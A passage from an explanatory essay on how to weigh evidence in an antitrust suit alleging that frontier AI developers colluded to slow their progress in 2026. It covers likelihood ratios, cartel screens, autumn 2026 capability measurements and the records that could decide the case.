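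Anyone who alleges collusion with "the government" has to say which office took part, what power it had and what the company received. In spring 2026, some officials were removing Anthropic's models from federal agencies while others were trying to expand access to them. A secret understanding with either group would not have bound the other, and neither group could have promised how a judge would rule.

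## Weighing the evidence for each explanation

Anyone comparing the explanations should write down what each one predicts before looking at the evidence, because someone who looks at the evidence first can make almost any fact fit.

| Observation | Competition | Ordinary regulation | Agreement among developers | Deal with officials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few developers | Expected if fixed costs are high | Expected if rules restrict entry | Expected only if members can keep newcomers out | Expected if officials protect insiders |
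| Similar release dates | Common, because rivals answer each other's launches | Expected if one approval date binds everyone | Expected if the agreement covers dates | Possible if officials ask everyone to wait |
| Rising prices | Expected when chips cost more | Expected when compliance costs more | Possible even when costs are flat | Possible if protected firms face few rivals |
| Shared safety rules | Possible if customers want them | Expected | Possible, as the agreement itself or as cover for it | Possible, as the price of protection |
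| Private messages between rivals | Some, about supplies or security | Some, about how to comply | Expected, about future plans | Less likely than messages with officials |
| Mutual monitoring of secret plans | Very unlikely | Unlikely, since inspectors do it | Expected | Possible, through an official |
| Punishment of a defector | Only price cuts that win customers | Fines under a published rule | Costly retaliation, or compensation | Lost contracts or protection |
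| A rule drafted by one developer | Possible, as lobbying against rivals | Common when officials lack expertise | No clear prediction | Expected if that developer is the favourite |
| A regulator suing that developer | No clear prediction | Expected if it breaks the rule | No clear prediction | Unlikely, unless another office sues or the deal has failed |

Few developers, similar release dates and rising prices are consistent with all four explanations, so they do little to distinguish between them without more detail, such as whether costs rose along with prices. A lawsuit by a regulator is some evidence against a deal with that regulator, but it barely affects the case for an agreement among developers, because officials may not know about one.

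### From evidence to odds

The likelihood ratio measures how well a fact separates two explanations. It is the probability of the fact under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. An investigator multiplies the odds by this ratio:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The numbers in this example are invented. An investigator starts with odds of 1 to 9 (a 10 percent probability) that several developers have agreed to delay their models.

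| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of collusion | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| There are few developers | 1 | 1 to 9 | 10% |
| They delayed models in the same month | 2 | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| One privately promised a rival to wait | 20 | 40 to 9 | 82% |

The investigator expected to find few developers whether or not they were colluding, so finding few doesn't change the estimated likelihood of collusion. Nearly all of the change in that estimate comes from the private promise.

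The result depends heavily on the starting odds. With starting odds of 1 to 99, the same evidence gives final odds of 40 to 99, a probability of only 29 percent. Nobody knows the right starting odds for frontier AI, so it is more honest to report the result for several than to pick one.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if each one takes account of the evidence already counted. Suppose two newspapers report the promise, and the second copied the story from the first. An investigator who gives both reports a ratio of 20 gets odds of 800 to 9, or 99 percent, but the second report should get a ratio of 1 because it adds no new information. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, the replies to Amodei's essay are not fully independent, though they are not copies of one another either. Once one chief executive has publicly welcomed a safety proposal, the others have a reason to do the same, with or without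 an agreement.

An innocent common cause can also make a fact useless as evidence. The ratio of 2 for simultaneous delays might come from a 60 percent chance of seeing them under an agreement and a 30 percent chance without one. If the investigator then learns that a chip supplier missed a delivery to all the developers, simultaneous delays might be 90 percent likely with or without an agreement. The ratio falls to 1, and the final odds fall to 20 to 9, or 69 percent. But the missed delivery has to be large enough to explain the delays. If the chips arrived three weeks late and every developer waited three months, most of the delay is still unexplained.

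### What cartel screens can find

Economists have also tried to detect cartels from market data alone, with tests called screens. Structural screens look for industries in which collusion would be easy. Harrington (2004), in *Detecting Cartels*, is pessimistic about them because he thinks cartels are rare. Even an ideal market for collusion, with two firms selling identical products to steady customers, probably has no cartel. Frontier AI has few firms, but it also has a lot of innovation, which the OECD (2013) notes makes cartels harder to sustain.

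Behavioural screens look for traces of collusion in prices, bids or sales. The best-known come from a 1993 study by the economists Robert Porter and Douglas Zona of 116 auctions for highway work in New York State. They already suspected five bidders, because one had been convicted of rigging an earlier contract and that case had named the other four as conspirators. The other firms' bids depended on how busy they were, as expected if bids reflect costs, but the suspects' bids did not. Porter and Zona then compared what determined the lowest bid with what determined the order of the higher ones. The same factors explained both among the unsuspected firms but not among the suspects, which makes sense if one suspect was bidding to win and the others were submitting high bids for show.

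A 1999 study examined bids to supply milk to schools around Cincinnati, where two of the three dairies suspected of collusion had confessed. Ordinary dairies bid higher for distant schools because longer deliveries cost more. Two of the suspects bid lower for distant schools than for nearby ones, probably because they were colluding near home and competing further away.

In both studies the researchers knew which firms to suspect and had others to compare them with. With less information, two tests can disagree even on the same data. Patrick Bajari and Lixin Ye examined 138 road maintenance contracts in Minnesota and the Dakotas. They tested two things that should hold if firms are competing: their bids should be unrelated once costs are taken into account, and they should respond to the same costs in the same way. Two pairs of firms each failed one of these tests, and both pairs included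 a firm previously sentenced for bid rigging.

Bajari and Ye then gave equal starting odds to competition and to collusion by each pair. After weighing the evidence, they put almost all the probability on competition. The collusion models fitted typical profit margins better, but they predicted margins of 34 or 58 percent on the most profitable contracts, where industry experts expected about 15. Harrington points out that experts see few such contracts and may judge them badly, which would make the result less reliable.

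Other screens test for unusually steady prices or market shares, because a cartel has reason to leave both alone when costs change rather than risk a dispute by renegotiating. Harrington reports that prices varied less during collusion over frozen perch and the feed additive lysine, but more during collusion over citric acid. Price wars between cartel members can make prices less steady, and market shares can swing when members take turns winning contracts.

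### Hits and false alarms

Screens have found real cartels. Harrington (2021), in *Cartel screening is for companies, law firms and economic consultancies*, describes how two professors discovered one by accident when they noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock exchange were avoiding prices that ended in odd eighths of a dollar. Switzerland's competition authority found another by searching for construction tenders in the canton of St. Gallen in which the losing bids were close together and the winning bid was well below them, according to its note in the OECD's *Data Screening Tools for Competition Investigations* (2022). The suspicious tenders led to a cluster of firms in one area. The authority opened an investigation in 2013 and penalized the firms in 2016. Every firm it had flagged was guilty, though the screen had missed two others.

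The same kind of screen can fail badly elsewhere. *A Machine Learning Approach for Flagging Incomplete Bid-rigging Cartels* (2020) applied thresholds from the Swiss work to tenders in which some bidders were outside the cartel. The thresholds classified only 8 to 14 percent of the tenders correctly. A newer method that also examines subgroups of bidders classified 77 to 86 percent correctly. In *Public procurement cartels*, Fazekas, Tóth and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 73 cartels from seven European countries. Its accuracy was 70 to 84 percent across all of them, compared with 94 to 97 percent when they trained and tested it on a single cartel.

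A screen for cartels can be highly accurate even if most of its alarms are false. *On suspicious tracks* (2023), a study of railway contracts, distinguishes recall, the share of real cartels that a screen catches, from precision, the share of its alarms that are right. Suppose 20 of 1,000 markets contain a cartel, and a screen catches 80 percent of cartels but also flags 10 percent of innocent markets. It raises 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so its precision is only 14 percent. An alarm is still useful evidence because its likelihood ratio of 8 multiplies the odds of a cartel by 8, but those odds started at only 20 to 980.

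This may be partly why authorities disagree about screening. The US Justice Department told the OECD in 2013 that the methods it had tried produced no solid leads. According to the OECD (2023), most of the 16 authorities that wrote to it for a 2022 discussion used screens or planned to, but almost entirely for public contracts. Those contracts produce thousands of comparable bids, whereas frontier developers release a few major models a year, no two alike. Researchers also have no proven AI cartels on which to train a screen.

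Screens also rarely distinguish an agreement from tacit collusion, which American law permits. The OECD describes a possible exception involving banks that helped set LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, by submitting sealed estimates each day. For about a year up to August 2007, their estimates were almost identical, and sometimes they all moved to the same new figure overnight. Banks that were only learning from one another's past estimates should have taken longer to converge. An equivalent for AI would be several developers all moving their secret release calendars by 30 days on the same day.

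### Screening for a slowdown in AI

A screen for pacing would need to measure progress instead of prices. Release dates are the easiest data to collect, but a developer could keep to its usual schedule and improve each model less. Growth in measured capability would show that slowdown, although public scores don't cover models that a developer keeps for its own use. Research spending would reveal more about those models, but it may not fall right away, because a developer that stops a training run still has to pay for the chips it has rented.

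Chip use should respond sooner. *Machine Learning for Detecting Collusion and Capacity Withholding in Wholesale Electricity Markets* (2025) found that companies in Italy's wholesale electricity market made fewer offers and offered less electricity during periods of collusion. A developer that withheld progress would similarly use fewer of its chips for training. It might leave the rest idle or use them to serve customers, but a surge in demand or repairs after a security breach could also reduce the number of chips used for training.

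An investigator also needs to choose the date of the suspected change without using the data being tested. Someone who searches a list of releases for the longest gap, then tests whether that gap is unusual, will often find a "slowdown" that is only due to chance. September 12 avoids this problem because it comes from Amodei's essay. Late July and the start of the private talks that OpenAI confirmed are also plausible dates. Testing three measures at each of the three dates requires nine tests. If the tests are independent and each has a 5 percent false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is 37 percent.

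Harrington notes that outsiders normally sell more when a cartel restricts its output. If the four defendants had slowed down, Meta and the Chinese developers should have gained ground on them. But this test could miss a real slowdown if Chinese developers learn partly from the leaders' models, because they would slow down too and the gap might not change.

Cartels can also try to defeat a screen, for example by raising prices gradually. Harrington thinks the best tests are those that are expensive to beat. Developers could not hide a joint slowdown by continuing to train models at full speed, because that would undo the slowdown.

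### Did anything slow after September 12?

No public measure clearly shows a slowdown. In late October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the lead on Epoch AI's capability index, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon was as close to the lead as Google had been since February. On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, beating the previous record of 169. Epoch AI says this was above the earlier trend for reasoning models but calls it "just one data point".

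| Measure | What it showed in autumn 2026 | Why it does not settle the question |
|---|---|---|
| Best capability score | A record in November, above the earlier trend | Much of the work probably predates the essay |
| Price of a given capability | Falling very fast | Efficiency can improve while the best models stand still |
| New computing capacity | Doubling every nine months | Buyers order chips long before they arrive |
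| OpenAI's spending on its own coding agents | Rising steeply | It covers one company and only part of its research |

The price and spending trends come from Epoch AI's October summary, so most of the data behind them must be older than the essay. Growth in computing capacity may have slowed somewhat since 2024, but Epoch AI found that the apparent slowdown was not statistically significant and might reflect a lull between generations of chips.

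METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had unusually close access to Anthropic. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes METR's finding that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. This is weaker evidence against a slowdown than it may seem, because most of the faster period came before September 2026. Progress could have dropped from three times the old rate to twice the old rate that month and still have looked fast. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also found on November 20 that the abilities needed for AI research were becoming harder to measure.

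The twelve weeks between the essay and December 5 are too short for most tests. METR's time horizon measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete. From 2019 to 2025 it doubled about every seven months. At that pace it would grow by 31 percent in twelve weeks, and at half that pace by 15 percent. But METR (2026) reports that even after it improved its method, the upper limit for one leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, was 2.3 times the central estimate. Giving two models the same tasks cancels some of the error, but probably not enough to reveal such a small difference.

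Release dates have a similar problem. Suppose major releases normally come 60 days apart on average, with a standard deviation of 30 days, and an agreement stretches the average to 80. In twelve weeks, each of the four defendants would complete about one interval between releases. The average of four intervals has a standard error of 30/√4, or 15 days, so a 20-day slowdown could easily be chance. Sixteen intervals would halve the error, but collecting them would take almost eleven months. An early count also leaves out the longest delays, because those models have not been released yet.

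The autumn's results are still some evidence against an agreement. If a record score was 50 percent likely without an agreement and 30 percent likely with one, the likelihood ratio is 0.6, and odds of 1 to 9 in favor of an agreement fall to 1 to 15. These figures are also invented, but it is reasonable for the odds to fall, because steady progress is mild evidence against a slowdown that had already taken effect. It is even weaker evidence against a promise to slow down later.

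### When silence counts

The *Buist* plaintiffs have no internal documents, but they have not had a chance to obtain any. If an agreement would have had a 5 percent chance of leaking by now, and there could be no such leak without one, the absence of a leak has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 and lowers a 10 percent probability of collusion only to about 9.5 percent. Finding nothing in a thorough search by a court would be stronger evidence against collusion. If the search had an 80 percent chance of finding a clear message under an agreement, and a 2 percent chance of finding a misleading one otherwise, finding nothing would lower the probability from 10 percent to about 2 percent.

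Missing documents are stronger evidence when a company should have them. A developer that says it delayed a model because of a failed safety test should be able to produce a record of that test. Deleting messages is weak evidence of guilt if the company did it under an old, routine policy, but much stronger evidence if it did so after being sued.

Rivals have ordinary reasons for secrecy too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. A company competing hard would do this, but a company in a secret slowdown might too, either to hide the agreement or because faster rivals would undermine it. The redactions therefore favour neither explanation by much. METR had the right to disclose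 that they existed and whether its findings depended on them, so readers at least know that the report is incomplete.

Denials are usually worthless as evidence because guilty and innocent companies both issue them. Accusers who treat a denial as confirmation would also have to treat an executive's failure to deny collusion as evidence against it, and few would accept that. Likewise, if finding a secret message would support the accusation, an honest search that finds none must weaken it, at least slightly.

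An accuser can avoid this trap by saying in advance what would change their mind. Someone who believes in a September slowdown could agree to drop the claim if it emerges that the developers' private talks covered only safety tests and their training runs kept growing. Defenders of the companies should do the same. They could accept, for example, that a shared release schedule with no safety reason would be very hard to explain innocently.

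### The records that would decide most

| Record | What it could show | Who could obtain it |
|---|---|---|
| Messages, notes and release plans | Whether a developer changed its plans because of a rival's promise | Plaintiffs, if their case reaches discovery, and competition authorities |
| A participant's testimony | Whether anyone made a commitment, and on what terms | The Justice Department, through its leniency programme |
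| Compute logs | Whether training slowed, when, and whether chips stood idle | Courts, authorities, and evaluators with enough access |
| Procurement files | Whether officials wrote requirements that only one developer could meet | Government auditors, legislators and sometimes losing bidders |
| Lobbying disclosures | Who paid to influence which rule | Anyone |
| Drafts of rules | Whose wording officials adopted | Legislators, courts and sometimes journalists |

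Messages and release plans would be the most useful for *Buist*, especially if their dates show what a developer intended before it heard from its rivals. Lobbying disclosures are the easiest to obtain but the least informative.

A leniency programme lets the first cartel member that confesses escape prosecution. Confessions can provide direct evidence of an agreement, which market data cannot. In the lysine case, an employee of Archer Daniels Midland became an informant, and the FBI filmed the cartel's meetings. But according to an article from Competition Policy International, leniency probably exposes mainly cartels that are already close to breaking up, so the most successful ones may never appear in the records. A developer that believes its safety talks are lawful would also see no reason to confess. If no developer applies for leniency, that is therefore only weak evidence that the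 companies made no agreement.

Cartels also come to light by accident. After the chemical company Clariant bought a business from Hoechst, Clariant's managers found evidence that the business had belonged to a cartel and reported it. A merger or a change of management at a frontier developer could similarly give someone access to old files and a reason to disclose them.

Compute logs would be the best evidence of whether developers slowed down. They should record how many chips each training run used and when it stopped, though someone would have to check that a developer had not moved the work to another data centre. If three developers had cut their largest runs in the same week and left the chips idle, investigators would need to find out why. Logs that showed training still growing at every developer would nearly rule out a slowdown in that period, but they would not rule out an agreement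 to slow down, because the developers could have made one and then broken it.
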